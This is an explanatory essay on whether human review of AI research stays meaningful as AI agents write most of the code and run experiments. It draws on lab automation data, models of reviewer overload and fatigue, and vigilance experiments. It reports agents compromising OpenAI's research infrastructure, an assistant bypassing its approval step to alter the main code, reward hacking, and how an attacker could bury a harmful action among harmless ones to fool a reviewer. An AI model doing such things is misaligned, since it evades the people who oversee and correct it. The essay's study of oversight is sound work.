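# Whether human oversight of AI research stays meaningful when AI does most of the work

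## What human oversight of automated AI research involves

Human oversight of automated AI research is people's supervision of the development of new AI systems when AI does much of the work. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which make the language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, now hand most of their programming and a growing share of their experiments to AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task in many steps using tools such as a code editor or a computing cluster. People still set goals, review results and approve decisions. This period, in which AI does much of the research but people oversee some of it, can be called partial automation.

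Supervision matters because the research produces the next AI system. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield point out in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) that a flaw introduced during training may never be discovered, and that removing it is expensive because the company has to train the model again. In 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between scientists, issued a consensus statement against letting AI systems replicate or improve themselves unless people explicitly approve and take part. A company could technically meet that demand with an employee who clicks "approve" all day, but whether the employee controls anything depends on what the job consists of.

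### The stages of the work

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, divide AI research into finding and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, divides it more finely, listing more than sixty tasks in six categories, from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. The two schemes agree closely enough that one can follow a piece of work from start to finish and ask what a person does at each stage.

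Human oversight starts with choosing a problem, such as finding a cheaper way to train or working out why the last model invents citations. The overseer also assigns computing power to the problem and drops it if it leads nowhere. AI does less of this work than of any other part of research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what the company's agents wrote. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) lists choosing problems among the things people still do better "for now".

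Anthropic's researchers took 129 moments from working sessions in which a colleague had taken a detour, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked each what it would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the human had the better next step. It preferred the step from the best model of November 2025 51% of the time, and the step from the best model of April 2026 64% of the time. Because the researchers picked moments where the human choice had room for improvement, the results are weak evidence of who has better judgement in general, but the rise over five months is stronger evidence that models are getting better at choosing next steps.

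Next someone has to turn the question into an experiment by choosing the model, the data, the comparison and the result that would count against the idea. The overseer checks that the experiment can answer the question and that it measures success the right way. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97% of the gap in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. The result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. When agents are this good at raising a score, much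 of the oversight consists of getting the rubric right, because a mistake in it will misdirect all 800 hours of work.

Experiments require code, and a change to a company's code usually arrives as a pull request, a proposed change that its author submits for review before anyone merges it. The overseer reads it, asks about anything that looks odd, and merges it or sends it back. This is the most familiar form of oversight in the process and the one most obviously under strain. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't read code as fast as Claude writes it.

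While an experiment runs, the overseer sets limits on what the agents may touch, watches for signs of failure, and stops the run if something goes wrong. For a large training run, this involves rules of thumb and interventions on the fly. Agents have become useful in this work. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude some text and access to the cluster. In about two hours, Claude found the obscure debugging flag responsible, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix, which would have taken a person two or three days. In such a case, the engineer no longer has to find the cause but does have to judge whether the agent found the real one.

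The same difficulty is worse in analysis, where the overseer decides which results to trust, because a wrong conclusion doesn't crash anything. A higher score may mean a better model, or it may come from reward hacking, in which an AI system exploits a flaw in the grading without doing the intended task.

Finally, someone decides whether to scale up, pause, train or release a model. OpenAI reports that people still make these decisions. For example, on July 20, 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company temporarily shut down the service it used for training. It also paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training by reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On August 7, the company confined work on its Astra model to more secure environments because of early evidence that the model had dangerous hacking ability. The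 computing power going to Astra-class models fell by a further 59% in the following week, but researchers moved to other models, which made up for about 85% of the drop. People can therefore still stop work on a model, but the effect may be limited to that model.

Whoever makes that last decision has probably not read the code or watched the runs. They rely on reports from the earlier stages, which agents increasingly help to write. OpenAI found that the use of agents grew between January and August in all six of Epoch AI's categories, including communication.

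### How far automation has gone

In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, up from a low single-digit percentage before the company launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024.

Anthropic warned that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity, since lines of code measure quantity and not quality. But a larger quantity of code still takes reviewers longer to check. If a colleague needed one hour to check an engineer's daily output in 2024, checking eight times as much code in the same way would take a whole working day.

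In September 2026 Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimated how much of all research work, including work other than coding, AI does. The Chinese technology site IT之家 described the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic drew about 15,000 research and development tasks from its internal records of July 2026 and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude grader rated the degree of automation. By this measure, Claude "led" about 26% of the work in August, up from under 1% in February, but did none of the measured work fully autonomously. Because a model was rating its own maker's work, the exact percentage deserves less weight than the upward trend.

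"Led" refers to level 4 on a scale Anthropic took from Epoch AI, which rates automation from 0 (no use of AI) to 5 (autonomous, with little or no human involvement). At level 2, AI assists, while the human mostly drives the work and "reviews everything". At level 3, AI collaborates by doing large chunks of the work under close direction, and the human still makes the decisions. At level 4, AI leads, "completing most of the task end to end from a high-level ask", while the "human supervises, course-corrects, and approves outputs". More than 90% of Anthropic's work was at level 3 or above.

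Bodkin and colleagues observe that that definition doesn't mention understanding. It also doesn't require people to review everything, a requirement the scale drops after level 2. These omissions aren't a fault in the scale, because Epoch AI built it to track automation rather than the quality of supervision. But the 26% figure could describe a company where people follow what Claude does and could explain it to a colleague, or one where they read a summary and approve the work.

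OpenAI's figures measure success at particular tasks. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), the company estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied widely by type of task. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reported that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models.

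OpenAI found in September that more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention over the previous six months. Bodkin and colleagues caution against treating this as proof that researchers understand what their agents are doing, because a person can intervene after understanding the code or can simply see that the program failed and tell the agent to try again. The staff also had a lot to keep track of, since by mid-August the research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every workday of human labour.

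An outside assessment of Anthropic reached a similar conclusion. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, examined the company's internal data and interviewed its staff from August to October 2026. It judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, according to a summary by the website Globaia. Most of the speed-up came from AI helping researchers, and AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers cannot check much of this.

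### Oversight and the oversight gap

None of these figures measures oversight itself, which first has to be defined. Chan and colleagues offer a good definition. An actor has oversight of AI research to the extent that it understands the process and exercises informed control over it to get the outputs it wants. Both parts are necessary, because a scientist may understand an experiment but be unable to stop it, or a manager may be able to stop it without knowing when to.

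Chan and colleagues then separate three quantities. Oversight demand is how much oversight the process needs. Oversight capacity is the ability to provide it: expertise, working hours, monitoring tools. Oversight achieved is what people actually do. The oversight gap is the difference between demand and achievement:

oversight gap = oversight demand − oversight achieved

Capacity is deliberately left out of the formula. A company may employ people who could find the flaw, give them excellent tools, and still skip the check because it costs money or because nobody bothers. Hiring more experts raises capacity but doesn't change the gap until those experts check something. People also disagree about the absolute level of demand because they weigh safety against speed and cost differently, so Chan and colleagues focus on how automation would change demand.

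Automation could narrow the oversight gap in several ways. If agents take over routine coding, researchers have more time to supervise. Agents leave logs and written reasoning, so an auditor can reconstruct their work in more detail than a human colleague's. AI can also do some of the checking, and do it continuously, which would be neither practical nor acceptable with human staff. Anthropic already works this way. According to IT之家, one automated system screens agents' actions before they happen and blocked roughly one in 47,000 in August. Another reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, of which about 50 go to a person. The need for oversight might also fall if agents come to make fewer mistakes than people.

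There are at least as many ways for automation to weaken oversight as to strengthen it. Agents may produce results that people find hard to follow, for instance because they use new mathematics, or make errors that people don't notice. Companies may employ fewer researchers, and those who remain may lose the knowledge of a codebase that comes from working in it, or be too rushed to use it. If very few remain, they could make decisions about dangerous capabilities without outside checks. The need for oversight could grow at the same time. Agents may make more errors than people do, through lack of ability, through reward hacking or because someone has tampered with their training data. They also produce more work per hour for someone to review. If progress speeds up, each decision carries higher stakes, because the next model may be a much bigger jump than the last.

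Several of these effects can operate at once, and a gain in reliability may be smaller than it looks. Suppose a team used to make 100 changes a week, five of them faulty, and agents now make 800 a week, eight of them faulty. The fault rate has fallen from 5% to 1%, but there are more faults each week.

Chan and colleagues present all this as a list of possibilities and ask companies to collect data that would show which ones occur. Output grows whether or not anyone plans for it, but most of the routes that narrow the gap depend on a choice, such as spending the saved hours on supervision. Chan and colleagues note that researchers could instead spend those hours making AI more capable, which would further raise the demand for oversight.

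### A working test of meaningful review

A review is meaningful if the reviewer understands the work, has the time and information to check it, can refuse it, and would refuse it if it were bad. Rubber-stamping is approving work without the scrutiny that could have led to a refusal.

In an invented case, an agent reports that a new way of filtering training data raises a model's score on a science test by three points. It submits a pull request of 4,000 lines, and every automated check passes. But the filter has let some of the test questions into the training data, so the model has seen the answers. Priya, a reviewer with eleven other requests waiting, reads the agent's summary, sees that the checks passed and approves the change after four minutes. Tom, another reviewer given the same request, wonders why a filter should help with science in particular. He searches the training data for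 the test questions, finds them and sends the change back.

Priya had the authority to refuse and perhaps the knowledge too, but she lacked time, and she would have seen the same things if the work had been sound. Her approval would have been a rubber stamp even then. A company therefore can't tell from its approval rate whether its reviews are meaningful, because a team that approves 99% of requests may have excellent agents or reviewers like Priya. The last condition concerns what a reviewer would do with bad work, which a company learns only when bad work turns up.

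Oversight can't require the reviewer to read every line. Chan and colleagues compare AI agents with higher-level programming languages, which let people write complex software that behaves roughly as intended, although hardly anyone inspects the underlying machine instructions. The comparison is only partly fair, because programmers trust the translation into machine instructions on the grounds that errors in it are rare, and an agent that fails at three quarters of one kind of coding task does not justify the same trust. Oversight can't require complete understanding either, because nobody can fully explain why a large model behaves as it does, and such a requirement would rule out all AI research, including research that people do by hand.

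Bodkin and colleagues propose a sensible middle standard, that the people responsible for a piece of work should thoroughly understand its design, how the code behaves and how the work was done, and be familiar with the main findings. Those people need not explain the internal causes of a model's behaviour beyond what the field knows. A team can divide this knowledge among its members, as long as each key aspect is understood by someone responsible. Bodkin and colleagues call approval that falls short of this "meaningless". That goes a little far, since a person who understands only part of a change can still catch an error in that part, but it seems right as a description of Priya's four minutes.

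A reviewer can end up like Priya without being lazy or incompetent, and researchers who study automation have names for the ways this happens. Automation complacency is checking an automated system too little because it usually works. Automation bias is following the system's advice instead of looking for evidence oneself, as when a reviewer treats the agent's summary as the result. The out-of-the-loop problem occurs when people lose track of what the automation is doing and therefore step in late or do the wrong thing. Deskilling, which is slower, is losing an ability, or never acquiring it, because a machine does the work instead. A future Tom might therefore have all afternoon to review the pull request and still not think to search the training data.

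## Why review might weaken as automation grows, and why it might not

Tom presumably learned to distrust surprising scores by running experiments himself, and the next reviewer may not learn this from only supervising agents. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained how this kind of skill is lost in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. She used "irony" to mean a result directly opposite to what one would expect, and her main one was that the more advanced an automatic system is, the more may depend on its human operator. People who write about oversight of AI still start from this paper.

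### The job that automation leaves behind

Designers who automate a plant tend to regard the operator as the unreliable part, and they automate every task they can. The operator is left with the other tasks, which nobody planned as a job. These are usually monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

Taking over from an automated system is harder than doing the job manually used to be. Something has already gone wrong, so the operator needs more skill than usual and fewer distractions, but skill fades without use. When experienced operators change a plant's output, they make a few small adjustments and the output settles at the new level. Beginners overshoot, and the output swings around the target. An expert who has spent a long time watching a screen may perform like a beginner again, and may not be able to tell whether the swings come from the fault or from clumsy handling.

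Knowledge also fades, and this part of the argument applies best to research. People remember what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the results. They also need to know its current state. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come in up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the plant. Someone answering an alarm doesn't have time for that and must act on very little information.

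People are bad at watching for rare events. An alarm helps, but someone still has to notice if the alarm breaks. A worse problem is that the operator has to check the decisions of a machine that was installed because it decides better than the operator does. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, nobody can follow it in real time. The operator can only decide whether the result looks acceptable, using the same judgement that the computer was supposed to improve on.

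In 1983, many of the people who monitored automatic plants had once run them by hand. Bainbridge worried that the new systems relied on skills that later generations of operators would not have. AI research in 2026 is probably at the same stage, since most people who review agents' code learned by writing code themselves. If they review well, that is weaker evidence than it seems that reviewers in ten years will too.

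A chemical plant operator may have only seconds to act, but a research reviewer can usually leave a pull request until the next day. Checking research can also be much easier than doing it. Tom didn't need to be able to invent the data filter to find test questions in its output. Bainbridge granted that people without time pressure "can be impressive problem solvers". Her argument therefore applies to AI research only if people must do some of the work to stay good at checking it, and if reviewers are short of time. The first assumption would look doubtful if researchers who had only supervised agents for several years found planted faults as often as colleagues who still wrote code. The second depends on how much work there is to review.

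### More work than people can read

Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of AI's output to overwhelm human oversight long before that output becomes too difficult for experts to understand. The reason is a piece of arithmetic from computer engineering known as Amdahl's law. If one stage takes a fraction f of the total time and becomes s times faster, while everything else stays the same, then

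overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

*Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), an analysis of AI in chip design, gives an example in which AI generates designs 20 times faster but the team finishes changes only 1.235 times faster, because generating the design had taken only a fifth of the time needed to finish a change.

Suppose a team of five engineers works a combined 200 hours a week and makes 100 changes, spending 160 hours on writing and 40 on review, or 24 minutes of review per change. Then agents take over all the writing. If the engineers do nothing but review, they can check 500 changes a week at 24 minutes each, and faster agents would not raise that limit. To merge 800, the engineers would have to cut each review to 15 minutes.

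In practice, as *Between Spark and Silicon* points out, stages can overlap, so an agent may write the next change while a person reviews the last one. But overlap doesn't give people more hours for reviewing. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human code review has already become the constraint at Anthropic, and the company describes this as a textbook case of Amdahl's law.

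A company in this position can wait for its reviewers or let them review less. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, gives a formula for the cost of reviewing less. If people submit V items, a share p of them contain an error, and reviewers detect a share d of the errors, then the number of errors that escape is

escaped errors = V × p × (1 − d)

Suppose 5% of the invented team's own changes were faulty and reviewers caught 60% of the faults. Only 2% of the agents' changes are faulty, but the team now merges 800 changes a week and still spends 40 hours on review, because the engineers have put their spare time into new projects. Reviewers therefore have three minutes for each change and catch 30% of the faults. In the last row of the table, the volume rises to 4,500 changes and the detection rate is optimistically kept at 30%.

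| Changes a week | Share faulty | Faults | Share caught | Faults that escape | Share caught that would hold escapes at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 5 | 60% | 2 | 60% |
| 800 | 2% | 16 | 30% | 11.2 | 87.5% |
| 4,500 | 2% | 90 | 30% | 63 | 97.8% |

The agents make fewer than half as many faults per change as the engineers did, but more than five times as many faults get past review each week. The team may not notice, because at 800 changes its reviewers catch 4.8 faults a week, up from 3, and a manager who counts caught faults will think that review has improved. Naito argues more generally that institutions can respond only to the errors they find.

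The fall from 60% to 30% is made up, but some evidence supports its direction. Naito cites research on patent examiners, who get less time per application when they are promoted. They then search less and grant more patents, and those patents are, on average, less likely to be valid.

Although the total number of escaped faults rose, the rate per change fell from 2% to 1.4%, and a company that does eight times as much work might reasonably accept more faults in total. That seems fair if each fault spoils one experiment, but less fair if any of them can end up inside a trained model, where removing it means training again.

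The table also treats every fault as a separate event, although agents that run on the same model may all make the same mistake. Suppose the 16 faults are one mistake repeated 16 times, and reviewers have a 30% chance of being able to recognise that kind of mistake. The average number missed is still 11.2, but reviewers now miss all 16 in seven weeks out of ten and catch them all in the other three. Repetition doesn't help reviewers who can't recognise the mistake, but it helps a great deal if they know the mistake and miss it only through haste. Sixteen separate 30% chances give them a better than 99% chance of spotting it at least once, after which they can search for the rest.

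Naito shows that hiring more reviewers does little to delay overload when the load grows at a compound rate. At growth of 30% a year, doubling review capacity postpones the overload by 2.6 years. If output grows eightfold in two years, it doubles every eight months, so doubling the staff postpones the overload by eight months.

Naito limits the argument, though, to institutions such as patent offices, courts and scientific journals, which accept submissions from anyone and can't control how many arrive. An AI company decides how many agents it runs. It can also refuse work, as some software projects already do. *The Final Bottleneck*, a programmer's essay, describes one called Pi that automatically closes pull requests from people its maintainers don't trust. The volume argument therefore applies to an AI company only if it lets output exceed what it can review, though competition gives it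 a reason to do so. The argument would be weaker if a company's output grew many times over and people looked just as hard for serious faults, but the number found later stayed flat.

### A reviewer who tires

Reviews are not all equally good, because people tire. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) compares two hypothetical guards, programs that decide which of an agent's actions can run immediately and which need a person's approval. One sends the person five requests a day and the other sends five hundred. By the three-hundredth harmless request, the person may be clicking "approve" out of habit and could approve a dangerous one too, so sending more requests doesn't necessarily make a guard safer.

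Turan turns this into a model. The chance r that a reviewer catches a dangerous action depends on the number of requests ℓ that the reviewer has already handled:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

C is the number of requests a person can handle before tiring. If C is 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 requests. The catch rate then falls to 60% after 45 requests and to its floor of 20% after 65.

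Turan judged that 83 of 125 actions a coding agent might take needed approval or blocking, then applied the formula to all 125. When the guard sent every action to a reviewer with a C of 25, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When it sent only the 64% it rated riskiest, 42% got through. For a reviewer with a C of 50, the best share to send was 72%, which let through 22% of the dangerous actions, compared with 39% when the guard sent everything. Sending more than these shares made the system less safe, because the extra requests left the reviewer less attention for the dangerous actions.

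An attacker could exploit reviewer fatigue by burying one harmful action among many harmless ones. In the simulation, when the attacker added 50 harmless actions, a guard that sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer let the harmful one through 40% of the time. A guard that sent only 26% of them stopped the attack until the attacker had added about 100. An honest agent with a lot of routine work tires its reviewer just as much.

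No human reviewer took part, and the result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, as Turan says. The formula also assumes that a fresh reviewer makes no mistakes, and it doesn't account for rest. Two thirds of the actions were dangerous, far more than in ordinary work. If real reviewers caught as many planted dangers at the end of a long day as at the start, the model would be wrong. The model may also overestimate how well real reviewers perform. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that the person who approves an agent's actions is usually working on something else while judging whether each step is accurate and safe and what it might lead to.

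If the model is roughly right, companies should ask people fewer and better-chosen questions. Anthropic's filter does this by passing only a tiny share of flagged transcripts to a person. The risk is then mostly in the transcripts the filter leaves out, which reviewers never see, however rested and attentive they are.

### A minimum of understanding

Review can also weaken when reviewers no longer understand the work, which rest won't fix. Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose a Cognitive Integrity Threshold, the minimum understanding of a task that a person in a given role must keep to oversee it. A person below the threshold provides what they call "empty oversight", still approving things but unable to work out what went wrong or fix it.

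Lin and colleagues break this understanding into three abilities. Verification is finding the flaw in an answer that sounds right. Reconstruction is rebuilding the reasoning, including its assumptions and dependencies, under time pressure and without the AI's summary. Boundary awareness is recognising when evidence is missing and the work should stop. They say strength in one can't make up for weakness in another. Tom used all three when he doubted the score, worked out how a filter could raise it in science alone, and sent the change back.

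This worry differs from complacency because someone below the threshold may pay full attention and see at once that a training run has failed, yet not know which assumption was wrong. They think better AI would not remove the worry, because people get fewer chances to practise when there are fewer failures. Bainbridge had similarly concluded that the most successful automatic systems may need the greatest investment in operator training.

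The claim that oversight collapses at a certain point, rather than declining gradually, is doubtful. Lin and colleagues argue that AI covers for a person's missing knowledge as long as things go normally, with tests passing and dashboards looking fine, but that the person is helpless when something unfamiliar breaks. That explains why a company would discover the problem suddenly, but the person's ability could still have declined gradually for years. The difference matters because every hour of practice does some good if the decline is gradual, whereas a company facing a sudden collapse needs above all to know at what point it would happen.

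Lin and colleagues don't measure where the threshold lies in any job. A company could look for it by testing how well people who have delegated different amounts of their work handle planted faults without AI. If scores declined smoothly with delegation, there would be no threshold, though the decline would still be a problem. The whole idea would be in doubt if people who scored badly without AI could reliably fix a failing project with it.

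Lin and colleagues say people can let some old skills go. In their example, a software developer can forget a language's exact syntax but must be able to reason about what has to stay true in the program, how it might fail, and why someone built it that way. If that is enough, people can hand over much of the work and still be in charge of it.

### Moving up a level

Programmers already gave up a lot of work when they moved from assembly code, which spells out a processor's instructions one by one, to languages such as C, which a program called a compiler translates into those instructions. They moved their attention to the source code and the design, and most of them no longer needed the skill they had lost. By the arguments above, the change should have gone badly, because programmers lost a skill and the volume of machine instructions grew far beyond what anyone could read.

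If agents resemble compilers, as Chan and colleagues suggest, then people can oversee the work without inspecting its lowest level. The head of a laboratory doesn't repeat every measurement her students make, and she may understand the project better than they do because she isn't absorbed in the details. A researcher who no longer writes code could spend the day checking whether the experiment answers the question, where the most serious mistakes are.

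In a small case described in *When Code Gets Cheap, Evaluation Gets Scarce* (Weber, Zimmermann and Franceschetti, 2026), Weber built a system for grading exams in three working days without writing any code by hand. She didn't review the code line by line either, but approved the descriptions of what each feature should do and then tried the features on real data. She found the worst defect, which made edits to one exam appear in another, by using the program after several hundred automated tests had missed it.

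It was also about as favourable a case as one could find, because Weber was the developer, the user and the expert on grading. Even so, deciding whether the program was right slowed her more than anything else. On the fifth day the AI assistant bypassed the step where she was supposed to approve changes, and she had to block it from altering the main code directly. People who work at a higher level depend on such barriers because they aren't watching the lower-level work, where an agent could get around them.

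Some evidence from larger projects suggests that developers reorganise their work in this way. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, watched 19 experienced developers supervise coding agents, then studied online discussions among other developers. Developers put more of their effort into planning, gave some of the supervision to other agents, and turned advice they kept repeating into instructions that agents could reuse. The study didn't measure whether developers catch more faults when they work this way.

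The comparison assumes that the lower level rarely fails, or fails in ways that people working at the higher level can notice. Chan and colleagues note that even compilers have rare bugs that can cause subtle problems. Agents fail more often. A compiler also translates precise code, whereas a request in English leaves most of the decisions to the agent. *The Final Bottleneck* observes that the core skill of engineering stayed the same when programmers moved from assembly to C, because they still had to think about memory and how a program's running time grows with the size of its task. An agent can take over that thinking as well.

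Some researchers who are moving from writing code to higher-level work don't describe the change as a promotion. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who says he barely looks at raw code any more and that researchers are losing "the ability and the will" to own work that models drive. He may be wrong about his colleagues, but his worry suggests that the strongest evidence against the optimists would be a series of serious faults that people working at the higher level could not have detected from there.

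### Using the freed time, the logs and AI reviewers

Besides moving up a level, a team can spend the time that automation frees on review. The invented team got into trouble because it kept its reviewing at 40 hours a week. If the engineers had put all 160 freed hours into review, each of the 800 changes would have had 15 minutes instead of three, and reviewers would surely have caught more than 30% of the faults. If the team had also stopped at 500 changes, each would have had the original 24 minutes. Reviewers would have caught 60% of the ten faults, missing four, while the team produced five times as much work as before. At 4,500 changes, however, even a team that does nothing but review has less than three minutes for each. The argument therefore assumes that managers want the freed time spent on review and that output doesn't grow too far. Records of how researchers spend their days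 would show whether the first assumption holds.

The fuller records that agents leave are especially useful against repeated mistakes, because a reviewer who finds one faulty change can search for every other change with the same fault. But the records help only if they are accurate and somebody reads them. Bainbridge noticed that plant operators who were required to keep a log could write down the numbers without taking them in. If auditors with the full logs found no more planted faults than auditors with only the finished work, the records would be of little use.

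AI can do some of the reading. At Anthropic, an automated reviewer checks every proposed change for bugs and security flaws. When the company tested it on old code, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the chatbot site claude.ai. The company's engineers had missed those bugs, so the figure is a rough guide to what an AI reviewer adds to human review. If it caught a third of the 11.2 faults that escaped the invented team each week, about 7.5 would remain. To leave two, it would have to catch 82%. The AI reviewer might also do worse on code that agents write, if it and the agents run on similar models and miss the same kinds of bugs.

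Naito objects that an AI reviewer can be wrong, so someone must verify it too. That is true, but verifying a reviewer takes less work than redoing all of its reviews. A company can plant a few hundred known faults and count how many the reviewer finds. This test can't measure how well the reviewer finds kinds of fault that nobody thought to plant.

Machines can do the checking for some work. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, notes that tests and formal proofs can keep the human effort of checking roughly constant however large the task is. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) predicts that companies will automate the checks on low-risk changes and save people's attention for high-risk ones. This works if the company can tell which changes are high-risk and if the tests resemble real use. Four features of Weber's grading system passed every test and then failed in use. The tests had replaced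 the web browser and the language model with simple stand-ins, and the faults arose when the features interacted with the real ones.

### Making fewer mistakes

Better agents need less checking. Liang calculates how often a person must step in during a long task to keep the chance of an error-free stretch between checks above 80%. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time needs a check every 22 steps. By the same formula, an agent that gets 99.9% of steps right needs one only every 223 steps. In Liang's model, human effort still grows in proportion to the size of the task unless the agent needs no help, but Liang admits that the assumptions more or less guarantee this. For example, an agent that learned during the task could need less and less help.

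A falling fault rate can offset rising volume if it falls fast enough. With reviewers who catch 60% of faults, the invented team could merge 800 changes a week and still let only two faults escape if the agents' fault rate fell to 0.625%, an eighth of the engineers' 5%, because the volume is eight times as high. The theory doesn't rule this out, and agents have been improving quickly. But more serious faults would escape if their rate fell more slowly than output rose, which could happen even while the rate of trivial faults fell almost to zero.

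Fewer faults would also give reviewers less practice at spotting them. In the original team, each engineer reviewed 20 changes a week and came across about one fault. If agents cut the fault rate to 0.1%, an engineer who reviewed 160 changes a week would see one about every six weeks.

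## Laboratory experiments on people monitoring automation

An engineer who meets one fault in six weeks has much the same job as a wartime radar operator looking for submarines. In 1943 the British air force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why its operators were missing German submarines on airborne radar, according to the review *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. He devised a test in which people watched the hand of a clock and reported its rare irregular movements. They caught fewer of these as the test went on, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement. The test lasted more than two hours, and *Revisiting the Concept of Vigilance* notes that even highly motivated people found it hard to stay attentive for that long without making mistakes.

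A falling detection rate can mean that people have become worse at telling a signal from a non-signal, or only that they have become more reluctant to report one. *Beyond detection rate* recommends separating the two with signal detection theory, which also counts false alarms:

sensitivity d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

H is the share of signals a person reports, and F is the share of non-signals the person reports by mistake. The function z turns a share into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, 16% about −1, and 2% about −2.

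Suppose a reviewer catches 84% of faulty changes in the morning and wrongly flags 16% of sound ones. Her sensitivity (d′) is then 2 and her response bias (c) is 0. By late afternoon she catches only 50% of faulty changes. If she now flags just 2% of sound ones, d′ is still 2 but c has risen to 1, so she can tell faulty changes from sound ones as well as before but wants more proof before she objects. If she still flags 16% of sound changes, d′ has fallen to 1, so she has become worse at telling them apart. Asking her to object more readily would help in the first case, but in the second she probably needs a rest.

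Psychologists have argued for decades about which of these happens. *The vigilance decrement*, a history of the research, describes a survey from the 1970s that listed more than ten experiments in which sensitivity did not fall. Sensitivity did fall in a series of experiments with a continuous clock test, all by one or other of two researchers. The fall in detection is therefore better established than its cause. The finding also applies more to a person watching a training run than to one reading a pull request, since Mackworth's volunteers couldn't pause the test to take a break.

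### Complacency when there is other work to do

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) tested people who had a machine helping them, unlike the clock watchers. Forty participants flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine looked for malfunctions in the aircraft's systems, and they were supposed to notice when the routine failed. For some participants, the routine caught a constant share of the malfunctions, either low or high. For others, its reliability switched between low and high every ten minutes.

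After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine detected substantially fewer of its failures than people with the changeable one. But when monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, regardless of how reliable the routine was. Participants could watch the gauges for half an hour, so boredom can't explain the missed failures. They apparently stopped watching because steering and fuel needed their attention and the routine seemed to be working as usual.

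A researcher who approves an agent's actions while writing a paper is in the same position as the participants who did badly. The experiment also suggests that uneven agents may keep reviewers more alert than dependable ones. OpenAI's agents are uneven, as they are far better at checking training runs than at complex coding. But their reliability varies by task, while the routine's varied over time.

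### Following an aid that is sometimes wrong

Complacency mostly concerns what people fail to look at. In *Automation*, a report to NASA on her work with Kathleen Mosier, Skitka also measured what people do when a machine gives them bad advice. She distinguishes errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the aid didn't alert them to it, from errors of commission, in which they follow the aid without checking other information, or even when that information contradicts it.

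Eighty students did a flight task on a computer for a little over an hour. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button when they passed a marker on a map, and pressed other buttons when gauges went into a red zone. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. Over 100 events, the aid was right 88 times, failed to announce six events, and gave a wrong instruction six times. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and the map were always accurate.

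| Average per person | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 events on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Events missed, of the 6 the aid did not announce | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.9 | not applicable |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid gave about 11 more correct responses than those without it on the 88 ordinary events, but about six fewer on the other twelve. The aid was therefore useful overall if every event is equally important. If a mistake on one of the twelve does more than 1.8 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, the aid does more harm than good. In AI research that ratio could easily be higher, because a fault that both the agent and the reviewer miss may end up inside a trained model.

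The students followed nearly four of the aid's six wrong instructions, although they could have checked each one by glancing at a gauge. They underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that about 82% of its instructions were correct when the true figure was 94%. Those who later agreed that the aid had let them "off-load responsibility" made more errors of both kinds, with a correlation of 0.66 for errors of commission. They may have handed over responsibility during the task, or only explained their mistakes that way afterwards.

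In Skitka's experiment with 144 students, 48 pairs made as many errors as 48 individuals working alone. Adding a second person therefore did not help, though many software teams already ask for two approvals on important changes. Across all conditions, people missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions.

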